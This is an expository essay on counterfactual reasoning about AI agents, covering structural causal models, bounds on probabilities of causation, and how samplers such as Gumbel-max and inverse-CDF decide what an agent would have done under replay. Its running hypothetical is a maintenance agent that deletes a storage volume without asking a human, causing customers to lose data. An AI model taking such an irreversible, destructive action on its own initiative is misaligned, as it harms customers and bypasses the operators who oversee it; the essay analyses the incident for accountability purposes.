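# Replayable AI policies and whether there is a fact about what an agent would have chosen

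## What a counterfactual about an AI agent's choice is

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "Had the driver braked a second earlier, the car would have stopped in time." *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) lists fault diagnosis, planning and the determination of liability as uses for such statements. In a malpractice case, as *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out, establishing fault means showing that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the lapse in care. But no one ever observes the alternative, because no one can go back and give the patient a different treatment.

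AI agents look like an exception. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or an email account, so the text it produces can change things in the world. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A neural network takes in everything written so far, called the context, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program called the sampler then uses random numbers to pick one. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Engineers can save the weights, the context and the random numbers, change one line of the context, and run the computation again, which they cannot do with a surgeon. So the question "what would the agent have done?" seems to have a definite answer, in a sense in which the same question about a person may not.

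Suppose a maintenance agent on a company's servers finds a storage volume that appears to be unused and deletes it, and customers lose data. Nothing in its instructions warned against deleting volumes. Afterwards, the company's engineers run the agent many times from the same point. It deletes the volume in 60 percent of the runs and asks a human first in the other 40 percent. When they add a one-line warning, it deletes the volume in 30 percent and asks first in 70 percent. Would the agent have deleted the volume during the incident if the warning had been there?

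The tempting reply, "with probability 0.3", correctly answers a slightly different question, and explaining why requires some technical background.

### Structural causal models

The standard tool for stating such questions exactly is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it by four parts:

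- the variables that the model explains;
- the exogenous variables, or noise, which stand for whatever the model leaves unexplained;
- one function for each explained variable, which takes that variable's direct causes and its own noise term and returns its value;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

The causes may not run in a circle, and in this version of the definition the noise terms are independent of one another.

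For the maintenance agent, three explained variables will do. Let W record whether the instructions contain the warning, A the agent's action (delete or ask), and H whether customers lose data. Then

A = f(W, U_A) and H = g(A, U_H).

U_A is the random input behind the choice. U_H covers everything else that affects the customers, such as whether someone had made a backup. W also has a noise term, which covers whatever led the operator to leave out the warning.

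The functions are deterministic and all the randomness is in the noise, so fixing the noise values determines everything else in the model. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) state in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that every model without circular causes has exactly one solution for each setting of the noise.

An intervention changes an equation. The intervention do(W = 1) replaces the function that determines W with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. An intervention can also replace a function with another function, which Everitt and colleagues call a soft intervention.

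### Fresh noise and kept noise

An interventional question is about what tends to happen if a variable is set to a certain value, with all the noise drawn afresh. For example, if the company adds the warning and runs the agent tomorrow, the probability of a deletion is 0.3. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in this particular case, so it keeps the noise of the actual case. The agent has already deleted the volume once, which gives us information about the random input it had.

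Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, answers the counterfactual question in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise from what actually happened. Action changes the equation that the supposition concerns. Prediction recomputes the outcome from the changed equations and the inferred noise. For the maintenance agent, this means finding the values of U_A compatible with a deletion without a warning, setting W to 1, and checking how many of those values still lead to a deletion. The evidence usually narrows the noise to a range of values rather than one, so the result is a probability.

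Two of Pearl's examples show how far interventional and counterfactual answers can differ. In the first, a player bets on a fair coin, calls heads and wins a dollar. No experiment will show that calling heads is better than calling tails, since each wins half the time, yet the player knows for certain that she would have lost had she called tails. In the second, a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and a single coin toss determines whether both are present or both are absent. The interventional probability that striking a match starts a fire is one half. But if nothing is burning, the oxygen must be missing, so the counterfactual probability that a struck match would have started a fire is zero.

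Ravfogel and colleagues complain that writing on language models uses the terms "intervention" and "counterfactual" loosely, and the complaint is fair. In much of the work presented as being about agents' counterfactuals, researchers draw new noise and report how often the outcome changes.

### The same probabilities, different answers

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 do not fix the answer about the deleted volume. Three programs show why.

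Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and deletes if the number is below the deletion probability, which is 0.6 without the warning and 0.3 with it. The same number then determines both choices. The agent deleted without the warning, so the number was below 0.6. Half of that range lies below 0.3, so the probability that the agent would have deleted with the warning is 0.5.

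Now suppose the software draws two unrelated numbers and uses one if there is no warning and the other if there is. The actual deletion is evidence only about the number that the software used, so the answer is 0.3, the same as the interventional figure.

Or suppose the software draws one random number and deletes if the number is below 0.6 without the warning, or above 0.7 with it. Since the agent actually deleted without the warning, the number must have been below 0.6, so the probability that it would also have deleted with the warning is 0.

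Each program deletes 60 percent of the time without the warning and 30 percent with it. An engineer could run all of them a million times in both conditions and find no difference between the programs. Balke and Pearl make the same point with an example about a party. Bob does what Ann does nine times out of ten, and this time both stayed at home. If the exceptions come from illness or a deadline, the probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had is 90 percent. If they come from Bob being angry with Ann and doing the opposite of what she does, the probability is 100 percent, because he would not have stayed at home with her if he had been angry.

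Balke and Pearl also supply a way to find every answer that the probabilities allow. Whatever the noise consists of, each of its values fixes both what the agent does without the warning and what it does with it, so there are only four possible patterns of response. The agent deletes either way in some share q of cases. Since it deletes without the warning in 0.6 of cases, it deletes only without the warning in 0.6 − q. Similarly, it deletes only with the warning in 0.3 − q, and it asks either way in the remaining 0.1 + q. No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.3. The agent in fact deleted without a warning. Among the cases where it does that, the fraction in which it would also have deleted with one is q divided by 0.6, so the answer lies between 0 and 0.5.

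| How the noise works | Deletes either way | Deletes only without the warning | Deletes only with the warning | Asks either way | Would it still have deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices move together | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Independent noise | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Choices move oppositely | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general result. They work with the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. For the missing warning, their formula puts this probability between 0.5 and 1, which is equivalent to a probability between 0 and 0.5 that the agent would have made the same choice with the warning. The formula assumes that whatever determined whether the warning was present did not influence the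 choice in any other way, which is reasonable if the operator writes the instructions before the software draws its random numbers. They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that they cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

One extra assumption gives an exact answer. If adding the warning can never turn an "ask" into a "delete", the fourth column of the table must be zero, q must be 0.3, and the answer is 0.5. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot test it, however plausible it seems. It is also riskier than it seems for a language model, because an added sentence shifts the probabilities of many tokens, and the meaning of the warning does not guarantee that every sequence of random numbers that led to "ask" without it will still do so with it. Whether monotonicity holds depends on how the software turns random numbers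 into choices. It holds for a single two-way choice under one popular design, the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds random noise to each option's log-probability and picks the option with the largest sum.

### Why replay seems to settle it

The investigation of Bob stops about here, because nobody can look inside him for the mechanism behind his choice. It can go further for the agent, because somebody wrote its mechanism. The claim that an agent's counterfactuals have plain answers rests on four premises.

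1. The equation that produces the agent's action is open to inspection, because it consists of code and stored weights.
2. The noise in that equation comes from a random number generator, and engineers can record it.
3. The equation and the noise together yield exactly one action.
4. Adding the warning changes one input to the equation and leaves the noise as it was.

If all four hold, abduction no longer requires inference, because the investigator can read the noise from a log, then change the input and run the program. Suppose the maintenance agent used the single-threshold program and the log shows that it drew 0.45. The agent deleted because 0.45 is below 0.6, but with the warning it would have asked, because 0.45 is above 0.3. If it had drawn 0.2, it would have deleted with or without the warning. The probability of 0.5 reflected only that the investigator didn't know which number was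 drawn, and once the number is known, the answer is yes or no.

Several researchers have come close to stating the claim outright. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) describes sampling from a language model as a way to observe both potential outcomes, with and without treatment, when ordinary studies can observe only one. It uses this to build test data for statistical methods. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) write token generation as a structural causal model. One function, defined by the network's architecture and weights, turns the text so far into token probabilities. Another function, the sampler, turns those probabilities and a noise term into a token. By reusing the noise values from the original run, they can compute, without further randomness, the text that the model would have produced from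 an altered prompt.

The same paper adds a condition that affects the first premise. Many different samplers produce the same token probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, as the three deletion programs do. It is therefore not enough to say that the agent "samples from the model's distribution", because that gives the 0.6 and the 0.3 but does not specify the mechanism. The premise is true of the sampling code that actually ran, but not of a description of that code that mentions only probabilities.

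The fourth premise, and the easiest to overlook, is that the random input would have been the same had the instructions been one line longer. This is false of the two-number program above, which uses a different number when it finds a warning. It can also fail by accident in real systems. Chatzi and colleagues note that restarting a random number generator from the same seed does not reproduce the sampler's behaviour when the altered input contains a different number of tokens.

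Everitt and colleagues model AI agents with structural causal influence models, an idea they trace to the statistician Philip Dawid. Some variables in such a model are decisions, and some are utilities, the quantities that the decision is meant to raise. Every variable has a noise variable, and every variable except the decisions has a function that sets its value. A decision gets its function only when someone selects a policy, which Everitt and colleagues define as a function from the decision's observations and its noise variable to an action. They include the noise variable so that a policy can act at random. With a policy selected, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, and "what would have happened" has its usual meaning. Their analysis covers a single decision. Oberst and Sontag model a sequence of decisions, where each action is a function of the history so far and a noise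 variable.

In these terms, the claim is that an AI agent's policy is a file. A model of a human decision also needs a policy, but nobody knows how to specify it. Giving the policy a private random input is a modelling choice. *Human Control* (2023) instead attaches noise only to variables that are not decisions, so any randomness in the choice would have to come from elsewhere, such as something the agent observes. The definition of Everitt and colleagues fits a language model better, because the model's sampler has its own random input.

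### Determinate, identifiable, recoverable

"There is an answer" can mean several things. A counterfactual is determinate if it has one true answer. It is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, fix that answer. It is recoverable if someone can still compute the answer from what was kept.

Suppose again that the maintenance agent used the single-threshold program and drew 0.45. It would then have asked, whether or not anybody knows the program or the number. An investigator who has only the test results cannot reach that answer, because her data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.5. If she learns which program ran, the probability is identified as exactly 0.5, but she still cannot tell what this agent would have done on this occasion. She can tell if she also has the logged number. If the vendor had deleted the weights before anyone tried the agent with the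 warning, the answer would still be determinate, but nobody could compute it any longer.

In practice, agents often lack recoverability. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points to hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change over time, and concludes that investigators need environment snapshots and random seeds as well as the text log. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds that models hosted by a provider may not repeat their output exactly even with the randomness set to zero.

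A structural causal model assumes that counterfactuals are determinate. Its functions are deterministic, so given the noise there is always one answer, for Bob as much as for a program. If people are like that, counterfactuals about them are determinate and just hard to identify. The assumption of determinism is close to a literal description of software, but for Bob it is an idealisation that may be false. It can fail even for software. Suppose the two-number program takes its numbers from a physical source of randomness and reads the second number only when it finds a warning. On the day of the incident, that second number never existed. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is a fact about how an unperformed chance event would have turned out, and saving the weights does not help to settle the question. An ordinary random number generator avoids the difficulty because it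 is a deterministic program, so its unread numbers have values that anyone with its state can calculate.

### A different input, a different action, different weights

"What if things had gone differently with the agent?" can mean several things, and rerunning the policy answers only some of them. Replaying an agent means running the same policy from a saved state, with the context either unchanged or changed in one stated respect. Shah's software for investigating agent failures has separate operations for editing the history, replacing the result of a tool call, forcing an action and swapping the model, each of which tests a different counterfactual.

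The warning example changes one input and keeps the policy and its noise fixed. Replay can test this kind of counterfactual directly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history should come with such a test, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with a history that differs only in the respect named. These tests are still rare. Two language models reviewed 41 papers on agent failure for that study, looking for ones that restored a state the agent could run from and then continued the same agent. One model counted one such paper, and the other counted three.

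A supposition about a different action, such as "Had the agent asked a human, would the customers still have their data?", instead sets A to "ask" directly. In the model, this removes the policy's equation for that step and the link to its random input. The policy therefore doesn't determine the action at that step, and rerunning it there wouldn't help answer the question. The investigator needs to know how the human would have replied, and what the agent and the rest of the company's systems would have done afterward. The policy can supply the agent's later actions, but only after someone has supplied the human's reply.

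If the weights are different, the question is whether another model, perhaps a newer version or one with more safety training, would have deleted the volume. Ravfogel and colleagues' formalism allows this question because it includes the weights among the variables of the causal model, so they can be intervened on. If the other weights exist and the sampler is the same, an engineer can run them on the saved context with the recorded random numbers and get a definite result. But that result is about what a different agent would have done, since the original policy plays no part in the run. If the other weights do not exist, because we are supposing that the developer had trained the model on different data, someone has to do that training first, and training has random inputs of its own.

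## How the sampler turns probabilities into a choice

Real samplers differ in the same way as the three made-up deletion programs in the previous section. Two standard designs match exactly in the probability they give each token, but they can differ in what they imply the agent would have done in a different context.

### One token, step by step

Suppose the maintenance agent has three options when it finds the storage volume: delete it, ask a human, or skip it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each option is a single token. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and usually needs several to express an action.

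The software produces the token as follows.

1. The network reads the context and computes a number for each token, its logit. Say the logits are 2.00 for "delete", 1.49 for "ask" and 1.08 for "skip".
2. The software divides every logit by the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses.
3. It converts the results into probabilities. If l_k is the logit of token k and T is the temperature, then p_k = exp(l_k / T) / Σ_j exp(l_j / T). At a temperature of 1, the three options get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At 0.5, they get 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, because a lower temperature favours the likeliest token.
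4. If the operator has asked for it, the software discards the least likely tokens.
5. A random number generator supplies one or more numbers, and the sampler combines them with the probabilities to pick a token.
6. The software adds the token to the context and starts again.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, works in this order. If the temperature is below 0.00001, it simply takes the likeliest token and makes no random draw.

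### Two samplers with the same probabilities

Inverse-CDF sampling (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function) needs one random number per token of output. The sampler puts the options in a fixed order and lays their probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. It then draws a number U, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and returns the option whose segment contains U:

token = the first j for which p_1 + … + p_j ≥ U.

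If the options are ordered delete, ask, skip, then "delete" covers the line from 0 to 0.5, "ask" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "skip" from 0.8 to 1. The chance that U lands in a segment equals the segment's length, so the sampler picks each option with that option's probability.

Gumbel-max sampling needs a separate random number for every option. For each option k, the sampler draws u_k between 0 and 1, turns it into Gumbel noise, g_k = −log(−log u_k), and returns

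token = the k with the largest value of log p_k + g_k.

It is less obvious that this picks option k with probability p_k. To see why, write E_k for −log u_k, which is an exponential random variable with an average of 1. Then log p_k + g_k equals log(p_k / E_k), so the winner is the option with the smallest value of E_k / p_k. We can think of E_k / p_k as the time at which option k finishes a race. The probability that option k is still running at time t is exp(−p_k t). For k to win at time t, it must finish then while all the others are still running, which has probability density

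p_k exp(−p_k t) × Π_{j≠k} exp(−p_j t) = p_k exp(−t),

because the probabilities add up to 1. Adding this up over all times from 0 to infinity gives p_k.

### Counterfactual stability

With inverse-CDF sampling, the order of the options doesn't affect their probabilities, but it can change the counterfactual. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under an alternative action. Outcome 2 occurred, so the random draw U was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same U, the alternative action would have led to outcome 3 if the outcomes were ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if they were ordered 1, 2, 4, 3.

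The change from outcome 2 to outcome 3 is odd because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Monotonicity rules out this kind of reversal when there are only two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag knew of no similar condition for variables with several unordered categories, such as a patient's possible next states, so they proposed one, called counterfactual stability.

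Let p be the actual probabilities and p' the altered ones, and suppose that outcome i occurred. A mechanism is counterfactually stable if, for every other outcome j,

p'_i / p_i ≥ p'_j / p_j implies that the counterfactual outcome is not j.

In other words, an outcome can displace the actual one only if its probability grew by a larger factor (or shrank by less).

Gumbel-max sampling has this property, and the proof is short. Suppose that the sampler chose i in fact and, with the same noise, would have chosen j under the altered probabilities. Then

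log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j, and

log p'_j + g_j > log p'_i + g_i.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves log p_i + log p'_j > log p_j + log p'_i, which rearranges to p'_j / p_j > p'_i / p_i. So j can replace i only if j's probability was multiplied by a larger factor than i's. The noise cancels only because it is the same in both inequalities, so the proof does not apply to a re-run with fresh noise.

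Oberst and Sontag also prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes. In the original warning example, the probability of "ask" grows by the larger factor, so the warning cannot turn an "ask" into a "delete".

### A case where the samplers disagree

Suppose the agent had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "delete", "ask" and "skip", and it asked a human. If one line of the context had been different, the probabilities would have been 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Would the agent still have asked?

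If the sampler uses inverse-CDF sampling in the order delete, ask, skip, then U was between 0.5 and 0.8, because the agent asked. In the altered context, "delete" covers 0 to 0.2, "ask" covers 0.2 to 0.5, and "skip" covers 0.5 to 1. Every value of U that led to "ask" now leads to "skip", so the agent would certainly have skipped the volume, even though the probability of asking is 0.3 in both contexts.

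Under Gumbel-max sampling, "ask" has to win both races with the same noise. It beats another option j in the actual context if E_j is greater than E_ask × p_j / p_ask, and in the altered context if E_j is greater than E_ask × p'_j / p'_ask. To win both times, it needs E_j to exceed E_ask × m_j, where m_j is the larger of the two odds, p_j / p_ask and p'_j / p'_ask. If E_ask equals t, all the other options meet this condition with probability exp(−t Σ m_j). Averaging over the possible values of t gives

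P("ask" in both contexts) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−t Σ m_j) dt = 1 / (1 + Σ m_j).

The same formula, for any number of options, appears as a proposition in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* by Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021).

The odds of "delete" against "ask" are 5/3 in the actual context and 2/3 in the altered one. For "skip" against "ask", they are 2/3 and 5/3. The larger figure is 5/3 for each, so the probability that the agent asks in both contexts is 1 / (1 + 5/3 + 5/3) = 3/13. The agent did ask, which had a probability of 3/10, so the probability that it would also have asked in the altered context is (3/13) / (3/10) = 10/13. Stability rules out "delete" because its probability fell while that of "ask" stayed the same. The remaining 3/13 is the probability that the agent would have chosen "skip".

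Some samplers sort the options from most to least likely before laying them on the line. In both contexts, "Ask" is the second most likely option and covers the line from 0.5 to 0.8, so with a sorting sampler the agent would certainly have asked.

| Sampler | Would have deleted | Would have asked | Would have skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, any sampler | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Inverse-CDF, order delete, ask, skip | 0 | 0 | 1 |
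| Inverse-CDF, sorted by probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 10/13 | 3/13 |

The figure of 10/13 comes from the Gumbel-max design, not from stability alone. For these two sets of probabilities, different stable mechanisms can give "ask" any probability from 0 to 1.

### Objections to stability

Researchers who study patients disagree about whether to assume stability at all. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and a court that wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. Haugh and Singal argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that anyone who assumes it should justify the assumption with knowledge of the subject.

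They also show that stability can permit outcomes it seems designed to exclude. Suppose that a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. The probability of "better" falls by a third under treatment, while the probability of "bad" stays the same. Stability therefore allows the patient to have had the bad outcome if treated, and the Gumbel-max model gives this a probability of 2/33, or about 6 percent. This happens because stability depends only on the probabilities and ignores that "bad" is worse than "better".

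Oberst and Sontag left open whether any mechanism other than Gumbel-max is both stable and able to reproduce every set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal report that Gumbel-max is not the only stable mechanism, and they recommend calculating the full range of answers instead of picking one mechanism. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) treats stability as an optional constraint in such a calculation and finds that it can narrow the range considerably.

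*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that without any constraint, the range may be too wide to be useful. It proposes a different assumption, that the outcome that occurred should be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in a fresh run, and that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't should be no more likely. This plausible assumption can be false of a program that someone might actually run. The fixed-order inverse-CDF sampler violates it in the example above, because "skip" didn't occur and has a probability of 0.5 in a fresh run but 1 in the counterfactual.

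Lorberbom and colleagues instead choose whichever mechanism works best for a stated purpose. For their main purpose, they give each outcome a numerical score and look for a mechanism that minimizes the variance of the difference in score between the actual and counterfactual outcomes. When the score was the outcome's place in the order, the variance was 8.14 for inverse-CDF sampling and 14.02 for Gumbel-max. When the score rose and fell irregularly along the order, the variance was 0.91 for inverse-CDF sampling, 0.50 for Gumbel-max, and 0.21 for one of the mechanisms they trained for this purpose.

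Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler can change the outcome as rarely as the probabilities allow for every pair of distributions, even with only three outcomes. In the three-option example, the actual and counterfactual choices could match in at most 70 percent of cases overall, and under Gumbel-max they match in about 63 percent. Lorberbom and colleagues accept that someone might call their way of choosing a mechanism unprincipled, since no experiment can confirm the choice. They reply that modellers can build principles such as stability into the criterion, and that modellers who are free to choose have a responsibility to choose well.

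### Discarding unlikely tokens

A model that uses Gumbel-max sampling may still not be stable in practice because of truncation, the fourth step in the list above. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a threshold p. Chatzi and colleagues note that neither method generally preserves the guarantee of stability.

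For example, it can fail when the operator keeps only the top two options. Suppose "delete", "ask" and "skip" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the software discards "skip", and the agent asks. In the altered context the probabilities are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, so "ask" now ranks last and the software discards it. With the same noise, the agent would have deleted the volume with probability 4/13, or about 31 percent, and otherwise skipped it. The choice can therefore change from "ask" to "delete" even though the probability of "delete" fell and that of "ask" stayed at 0.3 before the software discarded it.

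### The sampler that ran

These debates matter when nobody can inspect the mechanism. Oberst and Sontag built their method to examine treatment policies for sepsis, using simulated patients. No known process in a patient's body adds Gumbel noise to log-probabilities, so the counterfactuals rest on the assumption that the body behaves as if one did. Economists make a similar assumption when they use the same formula to model what consumers buy.

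We don't have to assume a mechanism for a deployed language model, because a particular piece of code produced the token. If that code was a Gumbel-max sampler, then 10/13 is the right probability for an investigator who knows the code but not the noise. If she also has the noise, she can calculate what the agent would have chosen. Suppose the noise E was 0.9 for "delete", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.4 for "skip". Dividing each probability by its noise gives 0.56, 1.00 and 0.50 in the actual context, so the agent asked. In the altered context, the figures are 0.22, 1.00 and 1.25, so it would have skipped the volume. If the noise for "skip" had been 0.8 instead, its figure in the altered context would have been 0.63, and the agent would have asked again.

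An investigator reading vLLM's current code would find that its standard method divides each token's probability by exponential noise and takes the largest result. This is the exponential-race form of Gumbel-max sampling. The developers explain in a comment that they avoid the multinomial function in the machine-learning library PyTorch because it forces the processor and the graphics chip to wait for each other.

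But on Nvidia chips, when the operator has turned on top-k or top-p truncation, vLLM normally draws the token with another library, FlashInfer, instead of using this method. FlashInfer uses rejection sampling, which proposes tokens at random and discards those that fail a test, so it doesn't have to sort the whole vocabulary. According to the comment on this function, its outputs are only "statistically equivalent" to those of the standard method, and the individual tokens may differ.

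FlashInfer can't handle requests that come with their own random seed (a number that fixes the generator's output), so vLLM returns to its standard sampling method when it receives one. If the incident happened on FlashInfer without a seed and an engineer adds one to make her tests repeatable, she switches to a different sampler, and her same-noise re-runs describe a different agent from the one in the incident. vLLM checks for seeds across the whole batch of requests that the server processes together, so one customer's seed can also change the sampler for another customer's agent.

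The sampling method also varies with the hardware. With AMD's sampling library, vLLM calls PyTorch's multinomial function if only top-k truncation is on. The word "multinomial" specifies the probabilities but not how the draw is made, so an investigator would have to read the code of the installed version. On one type of AMD chip, all the requests in a batch share the same noise if there are no seeds and no truncation. Two copies of an agent in the same batch would then tend to make the same choice, and a causal model that gives each copy independent noise would be wrong.

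On CPUs, an earlier version of vLLM's *topk topp sampler* drew its noise directly from an exponential distribution. The current version uses a seed to compute Gumbel noise separately for each token. Both are Gumbel-max samplers, but they turn the same seed into different noise, so a saved seed is of little use without the version number. vLLM also has a GPU sampler that takes a seed and a position in the text as inputs. If the position counts the prompt's tokens, adding a line of instructions to the prompt gives every later token different noise.

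Inverse-CDF sampling may also be in use. The company Modular makes another engine for running models. Its *gumbel sampling fused gpu* describes a function that adds Gumbel noise and picks the largest result, while its *toppminp gpu* describes a top-p sampler that sorts the tokens and samples by cumulative probability. The latter appears to be the sorted inverse-CDF method in the table, under which the agent would certainly have asked.

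Speculative decoding, a technique for making models faster, adds random draws. vLLM Academy's *Chapter 9*, an unofficial tutorial, explains that a smaller draft model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in a single pass. In the usual scheme, the software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/d), where p is the full model's probability for the token and d is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than d, with probability proportional to p − d. Any given token is proposed and accepted with probability min(p, d) and drawn as a replacement with probability p − min(p, d), so its total probability is p, exactly as in the full model.

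But the counterfactual now depends on the draft model. Suppose the altered line doesn't affect the draft model, which gives "delete", "ask" and "skip" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both contexts. With the same noise, it would have proposed "ask" again. The full model also gives "ask" a probability of 0.3 in the altered context, so the software would certainly have accepted it. A different draft model could have led to a different choice. To replay the agent exactly, an investigator needs the draft model's weights and the random numbers for the proposals, the acceptance tests and the replacements.

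### Does an arbitrary choice matter?

One might object that an answer is of little interest if it depends on such details. Developers choose samplers mainly for speed, and probably no one at the company thought about counterfactuals when setting up the server. If the company had run the same weights on different hardware, the true answer to "Would the agent still have asked?" could have changed from a certain yes to a certain no, even though the model would have been no more or less careful.

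The reply is right about questions about the model in general. If the company wants to know how strongly the model responds to warnings, or whether to add one tomorrow, it should look at the interventional probabilities, which are the same for every correct sampler.

But the reply fails for questions about what would have happened in one particular case. The player in Pearl's coin example would have lost her dollar if she had called tails, even though there was no good reason for the coin to land on heads. Similarly, the customers' data depended on one token on one day, and the sampler helped cause that token, even though its selection was arbitrary.

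The choice of sampler matters more in some cases than in others, and an investigator can calculate how much. Suppose a warning would have cut the probability of deletion from 0.6 to 0.03. With any sampler, the agent deletes both with and without the warning in at most 3 percent of cases. So, given an actual deletion, the probability that the warning would have prevented it is at least 95 percent (1 − 0.03/0.6), and the choice of sampler can only move it between 95 and 100 percent. In the example with three options, the choice of sampler can move the probability of asking anywhere from 0 to 1.

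The arbitrary choice of sampler is most worrying when someone has a stake in the result. In the original warning example, the sampler can move the probability that the warning would have prevented the deletion from 50 to 100 percent. A vendor that expected to blame its customers' instructions would benefit from a sampler that makes it 100 percent. No test of the agent's outputs in separate runs would reveal this choice, so a court would need to see the code.

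A developer can also have good reasons to choose a particular sampler. Chatzi and colleagues use Gumbel-max because its stability keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. If the maintenance agent used Gumbel-max without truncation, a change of context could turn an "ask" into a "delete" at a single step only if it made deletion more likely relative to asking. Using this sampler doesn't change the model's probabilities, but the developer has to choose it before the incident.

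## Generating the text the model would have written

An agent usually acts through many tokens. The maintenance agent may write several hundred tokens of reasoning and commands before it deletes a volume, and each one becomes part of the context for the next. If an added warning changes one early token, the probabilities for every later token can change too. To find out what the agent would have written, an investigator has to regenerate the whole sequence, using the noise that belongs to each choice.

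### Replaying with saved noise

Chatzi and colleagues turn their causal model of token generation into a short algorithm. While the model writes the original text, the software saves the internal state of the random number generator just before it draws the noise for each token. Suppose an engineer later wants to replace the token at position i. The algorithm has six steps.

1. Copy the original tokens at every position before i.
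2. Put the replacement at position i.
3. At the next position, j, load the generator state saved for j and regenerate the Gumbel noise u_j, which consists of one number for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Run the network on the altered text so far to get a new probability, d'_j(t), for each token t.
5. Append the token with the largest value of log d'_j(t) + u_j(t).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches the length limit.

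To change the prompt instead, the engineer edits it and starts at step 3 with the first output token. No step draws new random numbers, so the algorithm produces exactly one text, provided the network's arithmetic gives the same results each time.

Saving the noise itself for an output of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would mean storing 100 million numbers. Chatzi and colleagues report that a generator state in PyTorch takes 16 integers, so saving one state per token would take only 16,000 integers. Memory then grows with the length of the text, not with the length times the size of the vocabulary. Generating the counterfactual text takes almost no more computation than generating text normally.

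### How close the new text stays to the original

To see what the algorithm does, Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, for a short fantasy story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds the Golden Isle, watches its treasure fade and realises that she has lost her crew and her family. The researchers then kept the first sentence, except for changing "Lyra" to "Maeve", and had the model write the rest again.

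With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. The island now offered eternal youth, and a goddess vanished as Maeve approached. With the same noise, the next sentence and the start of the one after it matched the original word for word. Then the story changed, and Maeve used her wish to bring back a lost lover.

The divergence comes late because changing the name shifts the probabilities at every later position only slightly. At most positions the original token is still selected, but eventually two tokens are nearly tied and the shift changes which one is selected. The new token becomes part of the context, which shifts the next probabilities further.

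Other small edits to the first sentence had very uneven effects. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the ship, Lyra lost a battle against a rival captain. When they replaced "sea" with "blue", the sad ending became a happy one. Deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words. An investigator should therefore be careful with a single same-noise re-run. If the maintenance agent doesn't delete the volume when the warning is added, the warning might have prevented the deletion, but an irrelevant sentence might have prevented it too.

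Chatzi and colleagues also ran a larger test on Llama 3 and Ministral-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had each model answer them briefly. In each answer they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered answers per model. They then regenerated everything after the replaced token, both with the original noise and with fresh noise. For each result they measured the edit distance to the original answer, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length.

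For both models, the same-noise texts were closer to the originals than the fresh-noise texts were. This remained true with top-k and top-p truncation, even though truncation removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability. On Llama 3, an inverse-CDF sampler with a fixed token order also produced same-noise texts closer to the originals than fresh-noise texts were, but not as close as those from Gumbel-max.

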